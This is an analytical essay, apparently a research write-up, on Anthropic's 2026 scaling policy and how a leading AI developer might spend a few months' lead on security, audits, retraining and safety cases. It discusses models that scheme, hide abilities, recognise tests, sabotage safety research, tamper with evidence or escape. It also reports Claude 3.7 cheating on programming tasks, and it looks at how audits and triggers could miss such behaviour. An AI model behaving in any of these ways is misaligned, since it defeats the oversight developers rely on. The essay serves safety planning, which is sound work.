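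For a model this capable, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make an argument that the risk is contained. The developer should show that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state or an insider as senior as the chief executive, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves for some other reason. Because AI may have done much of the research behind this argument, the developer has to consider that the models may have tampered with the evidence.

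This would be very hard to do in a few months. Explaining the rewrite, Karnofsky said he saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If he is right, a delay under this rule would probably end because competitors had caught up, before the argument was finished.

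Anthropic can resume development when it no longer believes its lead is significant, but it doesn't say how many months make a lead significant. Unlike the company in the "self-immolation" scenario, it never has to let anyone overtake it. It also doesn't say which activities would stop, and "development" could cover everything from pretraining to small experiments.

### Could the rule bind while leads are short?

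Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and estimates that its nearest rival is four months behind, give or take two. To be safe, it has to assume its lead may be only two months. If "soon" means within three months, Anthropic lacks clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, so it has no duty to delay. If "soon" means within one month, the duty applies. In that case, if Anthropic regards any lead of more than one month as significant and the four-month estimate is correct, a full stop could last about three months.

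So the rule might lead to a useful delay or to none, depending on how Anthropic interprets two words. The rule depends on Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor, so being far ahead of most competitors wouldn't be enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones, but the nearest competitor is probably another American company. An ordinary lead of a few months satisfies the rule only if Anthropic reads "soon" narrowly and knows a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models.

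The rule is most likely to apply if automated research puts Anthropic far ahead of everyone else. That would be an important case, perhaps the most important, since the proposal is about the threshold for automated research. But the threshold comes late, because by the time Anthropic's models can replace its whole research staff or have doubled the pace of progress, its staff may already depend on them for much of the work of checking the models. The words "or will imminently develop" help a little, because Anthropic could have to stop before it finished such a model.

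The appendix has a second rule, which applies when rivals are at the same level and have strong evidence that they have contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their protection, and delay until it does. It has no similar duty when a careless rival is close behind. If Anthropic thinks AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, its risk report must explain the comparison, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. That would make the decision more public, but it doesn't require any delay.

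Anthropic also remains free to pause in other cases. In April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even where no rule in the appendix required it. Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification on its policy updates page and said that the same had been true in February. The sentence commits the company to considering a pause, and it means that nobody inside Anthropic can treat the appendix as a full list of reasons for stopping. The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 seems to be a pause of this kind, since Amodei presented it as voluntary and didn't claim a large lead.

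The board can also change the rule, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Karnofsky objects that the policy isn't so easy to revise in practice, and the February rewrite took him a year of work. But he thinks the commitments about competitors can do little good or harm as written. He regards them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, too weak to solve the coordination problem.

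### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea behind the policy in 2023, defends the rewrite by saying that the original aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal, and he regrets that the first version so strongly suggested a promise to pause alone.

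He also thinks the promise was doing harm. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping for years, staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. The ASL-3 requirement to make models hard to trick into helping with weapons was difficult but achievable, and it got many teams to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. He wants more goals of that kind. He argues that the risk reports should be more honest now that admitting a danger doesn't automatically stop the company.

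Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, it would look deluded in the present political climate. He expects competitors would speed up and probably find it easier to raise money and recruit, and he believes some companies not far behind would see the pause as an opportunity. But he thinks a lone pause could be right in future, and says he has written privately about the circumstances. He doesn't want Anthropic to promise one, because the decision would depend on politics and on how persuasive the evidence was, and he can't specify either well enough.

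Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, losing its place. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise, which they consider the best of the three. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

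But they also say the old promise was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing and might have brought in regulators. Anthropic won't face the same reaction if it publishes a report acknowledging an unacceptable risk and justifying its decision to go ahead. They worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable, reversing the race to the top. They add that if a collective action problem is the reason for the change, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

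In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises, but said that it had still broken them. He said that people had relied on those promises, and that trust between developers, and between developers and governments, would now be harder to build. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

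Whether "broken promise" is fair depends partly on which version of the policy someone relied on. In the 2023 text, Anthropic said it would pause in all but an extreme emergency. Under the October 2024 footnote, a careless competitor could release it from that commitment. But Anthropic never used that exception. It changed the rule before the condition for the exception had been met, writing in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen".

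The table below shows, case by case, the effect on a company with a lead if a model has crossed the relevant threshold and Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough.

| Position of competitors | Version 2, from October 2024 | Version 3, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly well behind | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Unknown | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
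| Careless, and at or near the threshold | May lower its safeguards and continue | No duty to delay |
| At or near the threshold, and all demonstrably careful | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |

When Anthropic is clearly ahead, the two versions are fairly similar, because a careless competitor could end the pause under either. The largest change is in the second row, where Anthropic used to have to pause unless it could identify a careless competitor and now has to pause only if it can rule out a close one. Because leads are a few months long and rivals' best models are hidden, Anthropic will probably be in that row much of the time. The new threshold also comes later than the one for automating an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic will develop more capable models before any of these duties apply.

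In a second post with the same title, Mowshowitz concludes that version 3 is a plan of action whose central principle is trust. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's test for whether that trust is justified. Wildeford argues that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

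## At what point in development should the lead be spent?

Anthropic's rule for a company in the lead takes effect late in development. A company could instead pause much earlier, while its models are still too weak to do research by themselves. The choice depends on how much more a month of safety work achieves near the capability threshold than it does earlier, and on whether the company would notice the threshold in time.

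### The case for waiting

One reason to spend the lead late is that nobody can study a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests on a system that loses track after an hour won't tell a developer much about whether a system that can run a research project would quietly sabotage it. A developer that waits can also use stronger AI systems for safety work, so it may make more progress in each month of its lead.

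A company that spends its lead early has less time to pause near dangerous capabilities. If it spends three months of a four-month lead two years before the threshold, it gets there with one month left, unless it races its rival to win back the other three. Waiting may also make a longer pause possible, since investors, employees and governments are more likely to accept one when they can see the danger in an existing model.

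Clymer gives the most direct version of this advice in *Planning for extreme AI risks*. His imaginary company should scale up quickly until it reaches his threshold, the threefold speed-up in research. Until then, it should use most of its safety resources to prepare, for example by improving security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. After that, it has to choose between handing safety research over to AI systems that do it better than people, helping bring about a long coordinated pause, and sacrificing its own position to slow other developers down.

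The drawback of scaling quickly is that it increases competition and causes everyone to reach the threshold sooner. That leaves less time for safety work that doesn't need strong models, such as securing computers.

### The case for starting earlier

Karnofsky argued the opposite early on, in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent, and thought that protective measures couldn't be ready by then. Good information security might take years to build, and nobody could predict when breakthroughs in alignment would come. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause covering general improvements in AI, the chips for large training runs and the algorithms.

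He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, and that it was hard to rule out a modest scale-up producing a dangerous one. Even a model of that generation, if stolen, might become more dangerous later as people found better ways to fine-tune it or gave it new tools. He imagined scaling up in small steps, with a pause after each, in a process that might last decades.

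But Karnofsky meant a global pause, and he was unsure whether a partial one would help. He supported policies under which companies would pause in agreed circumstances, because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all accept them. In hindsight, a company that spent a four-month lead in 2023 would have spent it on models nowhere near automating research. This favours waiting, though Karnofsky claimed only that the danger was hard to rule out.

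A stronger argument for starting early, based on events in 2026, is that a company may cross the threshold without noticing. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has to describe its risks in a prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

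In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Even so, the public didn't learn that it was a close call until sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is almost as long as a four-month lead.

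Such delays matter more as research speeds up. Suppose a company takes two months to recognise that it has crossed the threshold and another month to agree on a response. At the old pace, it overshoots by three months' worth of progress. At double the pace, it overshoots by six, and at triple, by nine. It then has to stop with a much more capable model than it planned for. Anthropic has warned investors that AI could make model development outpace the company's ability to build and test safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

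Safeguards also take a long time to build. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, well ahead of its target date. The work still took seven and a half months, even though Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind.

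Anthropic did that work while continuing to release models, so a company can prepare without pausing. But preparation takes people who could otherwise be making models more capable. Mathur reported that before its November delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models. The best compromise is probably to start early on whatever takes longest, accept that this slows the company a little, and save most of the lead for work that needs the strongest models.

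### Does a pause cut off the feedback that alignment needs?

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that alignment research improves when researchers can try methods on real models, see where they fail and correct them. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and relied mostly on theory. In her view, this achieved very little and let some misleading ideas take hold. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody could test it.

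The historical comparison applies poorly to a company in the lead today. Researchers before 2020 had no capable model, whereas a company that stops pretraining keeps its best one and can continue experimenting with it. Critics of Belrose also pointed out that the failure of the older theories doesn't show that newer methods work. Training a model to behave helpfully may change how it acts without giving it the aims its developers want.

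Researchers now seem to lack time more than they lack models to study. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A team that spent three months investigating the first would have finished about when the third was ready. With no new model for a few months, the team could catch up.

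Belrose's argument is much stronger against a pause that comes too early or lasts too long. If researchers spend years on one model, they may perfect methods that work only on that model. Karnofsky's approach of alternating small scale-ups and pauses would avoid this, but a company with a lead of a few months has time for only one or two such pauses.

### The jump after a pause

Another objection is that the lost progress comes back all at once. While a developer isn't training large models, it can still acquire chips and its researchers can still find better algorithms. When it resumes training, it uses both, and the next model is a bigger step than usual. This stored-up potential is often called an overhang. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that if a temporary ban covered large training runs but not chips or algorithms, lifting it might lead to "extraordinarily fast progress".

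Anthropic's policy treats a normal year of progress as a ninefold gain, with computing power and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. If a company starts a new model every six months, each model is roughly a threefold step up from the last.

| Pause before the next model | Size of the step if chips and algorithms both keep improving | Size of the step if only chips do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 3× |
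| 6 weeks | 3.9× | 3.4× |
| 4 months | 6.2× | 4.3× |
| 12 months | 27× | 9× |

The jump is small after six weeks and very large after a year. But even the largest jump in the table only brings the company to where it would have been without a pause. The harm comes from skipping the models in between, which might have shown the same problems in a milder form.

If one company pauses alone, its rivals will probably build some of those intermediate models, so the world doesn't face the full jump. The company can also resume gradually, by first training a model smaller than the largest it could train. It is more likely to do this if it still has some of its lead, which is a good reason not to spend it all.

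The jump could be much larger if the company pauses near the threshold, because AI systems could be improving the algorithms during the pause. If they tripled the speed of that research for four months, the step to the next model in the example would be 13-fold instead of 6.2-fold. A company that pauses late therefore has to restrict both pretraining and research on more capable models, or it may face a more dangerous step than the one it postponed.

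### Three possible triggers

To avoid arguing about timing at the last moment, a company can decide in advance what would make it stop.

| Trigger | What starts the pause | How it could come too late | How it might never come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | A model passes a test of a dangerous ability | The company runs the test after its staff have begun using the model | The company drops tests that its models have outgrown, or a model hides its ability |
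| Failed safety case | The company can't show, with evidence, that a model is safe enough | Reviewers find the flaw when the model is already in use | The company judges its own argument, or rewrites it until it passes |
| Observed acceleration | AI has made research much faster | The company needs months of results to see the change | AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, or nobody can show that AI is the cause |

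A measured capability is the easiest trigger to explain, but models can outgrow the tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by that August, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell a strong model from a stronger one. Models won't outgrow the standard of replacing the whole research staff so soon, but it may be too high. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to meeting it. A day later Anthropic said it had met its threshold by the other route, the doubling of progress, so it would have had no reason to stop if replacing the staff had been its only trigger.

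A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so in principle the developer stops when in doubt. How well this works depends largely on who reviews the argument and when. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the argument didn't adequately support its conclusion and overlooked how much research might accelerate before AI could fully automate it. By then, customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the case covered, for about three months. METR expected Anthropic to publish a corrected report, which is much easier than pausing.

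Observed acceleration is closest to what people fear about automated research. Anthropic's doubled-progress test is the clearest example, and it roughly matches Clymer's threefold line. In Anthropic's example, if AI tripled the speed of algorithmic research, algorithms would improve 27-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3). With the usual threefold growth in computing power, the total would be 81-fold, which Anthropic counts as doubled progress.

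But a doubling takes time to show up. Suppose progress doubles in speed overnight and the company measures its average pace over the past twelve months. The measured pace is 1.25 times the old pace after three months and 1.5 times after six. It reaches 2 times only after a year, when the company has already made what would have been two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Measuring over a shorter period would show the change sooner, but would include so few models that an unusually good one could distort the result.

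METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The measurement is so uncertain that this range includes both a clear miss and a clear pass. The evidence also depends on models that the public can't see. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise steady progress.

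The cause is also disputed. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up, whereas METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. Employees' estimates don't settle the question, because those using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive when progress had only about doubled. The test would also never be met if AI's help only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

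To reduce the delay, Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects, as well as one that it has observed, as meeting the test. It used this option on 10 November, when it based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, Zinner reported. But forecasts can be badly wrong. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Outsiders can't properly check Anthropic's forecasts, because it kept some of them out of METR's published assessment. And meeting the test doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause, since its rule also depends on how close competitors are.

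A company can allow for slow detection by setting its trigger below the capability level it fears. If it expects to need three months to notice and respond, and research may by then be running at double speed, it should aim to stop while it is still six months of normal progress away from that level. It could also agree to stop when any one of the three triggers is met. Both precautions would cause some false alarms, and each false alarm would use up part of the lead.

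The best moment to stop is probably just before a large pretraining run, when there is no new model to steal or contain. Anthropic's November delay came at this point. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. That condition is closer to a safety case than to either of the other triggers, although Anthropic will be judging its own work.

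## What would the developer do with the months?

When a company stops making its models more capable, its newest model becomes its main research subject. Staff have to protect it from theft, find out whether it has the aims they intended, correct it if it doesn't, and give outsiders evidence they can check.

At least three documents list this work in detail. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes alignment measures for an imaginary AI company, Magma. *The Checklist* (Sam Bowman, 2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would have to accomplish for the development of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, but he was giving his own opinion and warned that most people there would disagree with some of it. The third, the AI 2040 roadmap, sets out Plan C and is the only one built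 around a pause.

Bowman puts most of his list in a preparatory stage, before AI can replace people in every job they can do remotely. A company that began this work only at the start of a four-month pause would make little progress.

### Securing the weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the theft could end the company's lead. So security engineers reduce the number of people and machines that can read the weights, and they may move the model to computers disconnected from outside networks. To test these defenses, the company can hire a skilled outside team, give it resources similar to those of the attackers the company fears, and see whether the team can steal the weights.

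Bowman describes two security standards. When AI is starting to replace remote workers, the company should be able to withstand all but the most sophisticated state attackers. He thinks this is about the most it can do without seriously interfering with its research. The second standard, which comes later, is protection against a top-priority attack by the most advanced states. Meeting it would make it much harder for most researchers to do their jobs. One commenter wanted this stricter standard in place sooner, once AI made AI researchers more than five times as productive.

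A company that stops near the threshold for automated research may already be close to that fivefold figure. Meeting the stricter standard would also disrupt research least during the pause, because much of that research has already stopped. But Karnofsky estimates that full protection would take years, so a few months are probably only enough to finish and test what the company has already begun.

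The roadmap makes the weights the top security priority. Research methods are harder to protect because, as Bowman points out, a valuable finding may fit into a few sentences that departing employees will remember. The roadmap also warns that an outsider could tamper with a model's training so that it secretly serves them. This would be disastrous if the company later let that model take over its research, so security staff have to guard against tampering as well as theft.

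### Testing for unintended aims

Alignment researchers then audit the model. They put it in many realistic situations, including some where it could cheat or exceed its instructions, and study what it does. Karnofsky wanted these audits to be intense and partly random, to make them hard for a model to prepare for.

The roadmap ranks model behaviours by how important they are to prevent. The first is secretly shaping successors to share the model's aims, followed by sabotaging safety research, gaining political influence inside the company, and escaping. Escape ranks below the other three because the leading company has a great deal of computing power, so a model with bad aims might achieve more by staying.

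Researchers can check whether the model recognises tests by comparing its behaviour in them with its behaviour in ordinary work, and by seeing whether the behaviour changes when a test looks more artificial. Bowman wants separate evidence that the tests are reliable once models can recognise them. A second team could provide some by deliberately training models with bad aims, mixing them with normal ones, and seeing how many the auditors catch.

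Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the model's aims are seriously wrong, which is roughly what a commenter on *The Checklist* guessed for a company that makes only a token effort. If the auditors catch 80 percent of such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8 percent. If they catch 95 percent, it falls to about 2 percent. The real figures would probably be higher, because a deliberately planted aim may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* adds that if skilled researchers fail to build a bad model that passes all the tests, this is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can go wrong in so many other ways.

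### Finding the cause and retraining

*Putting up Bumpers* describes what to do when an audit finds a problem. Engineers search the training records for a likely cause, such as a badly designed reward or mislabelled data. They go back to a version of the model from before the problem arose and retrain it differently from there. Then the auditors test the new version.

The engineers repeat only the later stages of training, so they can keep working during a pause in pretraining. The company would need to exempt corrections from any ban on reinforcement learning. In an early example, Anthropic reports that it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found the model cheating on programming tasks, and partly solved the problem by changing its training. This is modest evidence for the method, since cheating on code is easier to spot than a hidden long-term aim.

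Most of Karnofsky's measures are ways to improve training. He wanted people to score the model's work accurately enough that it didn't learn to fool them, to prepare it for situations unlike those it usually met in training, and to have AI systems check one another. He thought it might help to punish bad behaviour especially heavily when it was hard to catch, so that even a small chance of detection would discourage deception. Critics replied that the scorers would have to know which behaviour was hard to catch and avoid punishing innocent behaviour by mistake.

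Retraining also makes the tests less reliable, because each time the company retrains a model for failing one, it may be selecting for a model that hides the same problem better. Anthropic thinks that with about half a dozen excellent and varied tests, a developer could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times. With only two or three, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure. If each test misses a bad model one time in three and their failures are unrelated, two tests together miss it one time in nine, and six miss it one time in 729. Real tests miss some of the same problems, so adding more helps less than this.

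The roadmap has researchers hold back some tests and never train the model on them. Ideally, the model would pass these tests after only one or two rounds of correction. If the same problem keeps coming back, Anthropic would have the developer change its plans and explain why alignment looks so difficult.

If the company catches a model deliberately working against it, the roadmap also recommends that the company reconsider how it is using the model and tell the public. The company should keep records that others can verify, because rival companies and governments may suspect it of staging the incident.

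### Looking inside the model

The lists disagree sharply about interpretability. Bowman expects a deep interpretability effort to produce evidence of safety that hardly anything else can. His ideal is roughly a proof that a model has some property, though he thinks smaller successes would also be valuable. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a list of what Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, would do with slower AI development. Much better interpretability is the first item on it.

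In the roadmap, interpretability is one item in a miscellaneous category. The roadmap divides research effort based on a scenario in which researchers have made only limited progress, with some methods that help them interpret behavioural tests. A commenter on Bowman's list thought there was less than a 20 percent chance that the kind of interpretability he had in mind would reduce the risk even threefold. It may matter that both optimists work for a company that has invested heavily in this research.

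Anthropic reported that in its first major trial, several methods, some based on interpretability, revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests did not readily show. But the conditions were fairly favourable. During a pause, researchers could run the same kind of trial on models with planted aims, without telling the auditors what to look for. A company with four months can't plan on a breakthrough, so it should mostly apply the tools it already has.

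### Moving people and computers

Computers are the quickest resource to shift to safety work. When managers cancel a pretraining run, the chips reserved for it become available for audits and experiments. Staff who trained the model can also help immediately, because they know where to look for the cause of a fault. Other capability researchers may need weeks to learn a new subject.

Bowman expects engineers' time to be scarce because the company won't trust its models with full access to its systems. He also wants the company to prepare for a pause, since preparation could determine whether it recovers from the damage to its finances and morale. Managers can judge the transfer of staff better by how many audits and experiments get finished each week than by how many people have moved.

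A company could instead promise a minimum share of its computing power to safety. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI Futures Project has suggested such a rule for American developers, and Mowshowitz likes the idea but sees obvious difficulties in defining what counts. For example, the roadmap proposes training AI to do difficult conceptual research so that it can help with safety, while acknowledging that this is capabilities research and could speed up AI progress.

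### Using AI for safety research

Bowman calls the second stage of his plan "Making the AI Do Our Homework". Models can start with work that people can check fairly quickly, such as writing code for experiments, building tests and looking for security weaknesses. They can take on harder research later if the evidence supports trusting them with it.

According to the roadmap, AI will probably help less with safety research than with capabilities research, because safety results are often harder to check. The roadmap estimates that safety research will go about 3 times as fast on average during the period when AI's boost to capability researchers' productivity grows from 3 times to 15 times. One version of the estimate raises the capability figure to the power of 0.6, which gives a safety speed-up of 1.9 times at the start of that period and 5.1 times at the end.

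The developer can test a model that does research by giving it problems whose answers are known but unpublished, and by repeating a sample of its experiments. Neither check is enough by itself, since a model could do good work on most problems and sabotage an important one. Anthropic warns that a company with misaligned models will either lose a great deal because it can't trust its best tools, or trust them and let them undermine the work. The developer therefore has good reason to finish a first audit before giving the model much responsibility for safety research, even though the audit uses up part of the lead.

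In a response reproduced under *The Checklist*, Mowshowitz complains that Bowman's plan for this stage amounts to doing the safety work carefully, without a way to solve alignment. The roadmap describes methods in more detail but also relies on trial and error, with more theoretical approaches as a fallback if testing and correcting models doesn't work well enough.

### Making a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model won't cause a stated harm in a stated setting. Bowman wants the company to keep a few draft cases up to date long before it needs one, and to choose research projects partly by whether they would fill a gap in those drafts. In his plan, the research teams make the argument and separate teams inside the company check it for mistakes. The board makes the final decision, with help from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners.

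He also wants widely respected outside organisations to judge these cases, and calls their absence the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic can't directly address. A commenter replied that Anthropic could do a good deal to help. Thomas would use slower development to give independent auditors more resources and much more practice. An outside review counts for little unless the reviewers have access to the underlying evidence and the company is willing to stop if they reject its argument.

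The plans differ on how strong the argument can be. Bowman wants public evidence that the company meets a high, clearly specified standard. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic largely gives up on highly confident arguments from principle because it doubts that the necessary understanding will come in time. The roadmap accepts that a company under Plan C may proceed despite substantial risk if letting others overtake it looks more dangerous. A reviewer might find that a case fails to show the model is safe but does show it is safer than what a rival would build.

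### Releasing the model carefully

The company can also use the time to release its existing model cautiously, as long as it doesn't build a more capable one. The three lists differ on how much release matters. Bowman wants alignment methods that work for customers as well as in-house, partly to keep the company in business. The roadmap focuses on getting AI to do safety research inside the company. Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* treats deployment as a way to reduce the risk from other people's AI.

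The developer could give selected defenders access first. For example, organisations that maintain widely used software could use the model to find and repair security flaws before criminals have anything as capable. Those repairs would help even if the next attack came from a rival's model, which research on the developer's own model can't achieve. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond says defenders had only a narrow window to prepare for open-weight models, which anyone can download, with abilities like those of Mythos. Bowman suggests that a developer that isn't fully confident in a powerful model could restrict access to carefully vetted partners or monitor the model's use especially closely.

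A staged release, which goes from a few users to many with a check at each step, can reveal rare problems that tests miss. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks. A 10,000-task audit has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. If the first group of customers gives the model a million tasks, the company should expect about ten failures while it would still have only a small number of users to withdraw the model from. Staged release only makes sense for failures that people can recover from, so audits still have to rule out the unrecoverable ones first.

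The company should also warn governments, which can require rivals to slow down. A successful warning could provide more time than the company's own lead. Karnofsky advises building relationships with officials in advance, since a badly handled warning might persuade a government to deploy the most advanced AI before its rivals do. Bowman recommends simple, rigorous demonstrations that people without technical training can understand. One clear example of a model deceiving its developers may be more useful in a warning than a long report on average test scores.

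### A four-month budget

The illustrative budget below is for a company with a four-month lead, or about 17 weeks, over a rival that keeps moving at the same pace. The company plans to stop pretraining and research on more capable models for about three months and save the last month of its lead. An audit takes three weeks, finding the cause of a fault takes two, and retraining takes two. The first audit finds a fault that needs correcting.

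| Month | Work on the model | Release and outside contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weeks 1–4) | Tighten security and move staff. Finish the first audit in week 3, then start looking for the cause of the fault | Outside reviewers begin work. Officials receive a first briefing, and the company chooses defenders |
| 2 (weeks 5–8) | Find the cause by week 5, retrain in weeks 6 and 7, and start the second audit | A few defenders use the model for security repairs, under close supervision |
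| 3 (weeks 9–13) | Finish the second audit in week 10 and decide what to do. If it goes well, complete the safety case and review. If it goes badly, start another round of correction | If the audit goes well, prepare a staged release. If it goes badly, restrict access further and show officials the evidence |
| 4 (weeks 14–17) | If the review goes well, save this month. If the second audit went badly, finish retraining in week 14 and audit again until week 17 | If all is well, begin the staged release. Otherwise, hold the release back |

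The decision at the end of week 10 should follow rules that the company wrote before the pause. The company could agree to extend the pause if the second audit finds serious signs of unintended aims, or if the auditors catch too few of the models with planted aims. Without such rules, managers worried about a rival will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Extending the pause would use up the month the company had reserved for its AI systems to do safety research after a handover. If the second audit fails, the company doesn't yet have systems it can trust with that work, so the month is probably better spent on another correction. Under the roadmap, the company would lengthen the pause if there were more evidence of scheming and shorten it if rivals were getting closer. The decision is difficult because both could happen at once.

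Another round takes seven weeks, which is all the time the company has left. That leaves no separate time for outside review at the end, so the reviewers have to work alongside the auditors from the start. If the company has overestimated its lead and has only three months, its rival will catch up in week 13, halfway through the second retraining. A pause of six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's November delay, would end halfway through the first retraining.

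A bad test result might also be a reason to let another company go first. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* suggests that leading companies agree to deploy the most aligned AI together, whichever of them developed it. In an accompanying example, one company starts with a 10 percent chance of building a well-aligned system and another with 4 percent. Testing has an 80 percent chance of lowering the first company's estimate for its own system to 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 42 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but most of the time the company will end up preferring its rival's system.

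### What extra staff can't speed up

Some of this work takes a certain amount of time however many people the company assigns to it.

| Task | What more staff can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Find and fix more weaknesses at once | Building secure facilities and replacing equipment |
| Long-running tests | Examine more cases in parallel | Watching how a model behaves over a week of work |
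| Retraining | Prepare better data and spot errors sooner | The training run, in which each step depends on the one before |
| AI-led research | Check more results | Understanding a new idea well enough to rely on it |
| Outside review | Read more of the evidence | Gaining access, learning the system and waiting for new experiments |
| Staged release | Investigate more complaints | Waiting for rare failures to appear in ordinary use |
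| Warning governments | Prepare clearer evidence | Earning officials' trust and waiting for them to decide |

More chips can shorten some training runs, and faster models can complete some tests sooner. But the roadmap predicts that people's ability to understand AI's research will start to limit progress. More capable models would not help much then, because the company would have to hold them back while its staff checked the work they had already done.

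In the budget, a round of correction takes seven weeks. Suppose retraining takes two of those weeks and fixed-length tests take another one and a half. If the company doubled its staff and the rest of the work took half as long, a round would take five and a quarter weeks. Even with unlimited staff, it would take three and a half.

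## Can a few months produce enough progress in alignment?

Extra staff can only shorten a safety programme so far, so Plan C, in which a company spends its own lead, depends on AI doing much of the research. Whether four months is enough also depends on whether the company wants to correct known faults in its current model, build an AI it can trust to carry on the research, or work out how to make superintelligence safe. The evidence is fairly encouraging for correcting known faults and much weaker for the other two goals.

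### How months could become years

The hopeful argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that AI systems could do the research faster than people, and a company with enough chips could run many of them at once. He thinks that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of work, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it quickly. If people can slow the growth of AI's capabilities only a little, he thinks their prospects depend largely on whether they can automate this research safely.

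Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP first and finish faster with its help. If they couldn't, they might still manage to build the MVP, and it might help them with the rest.

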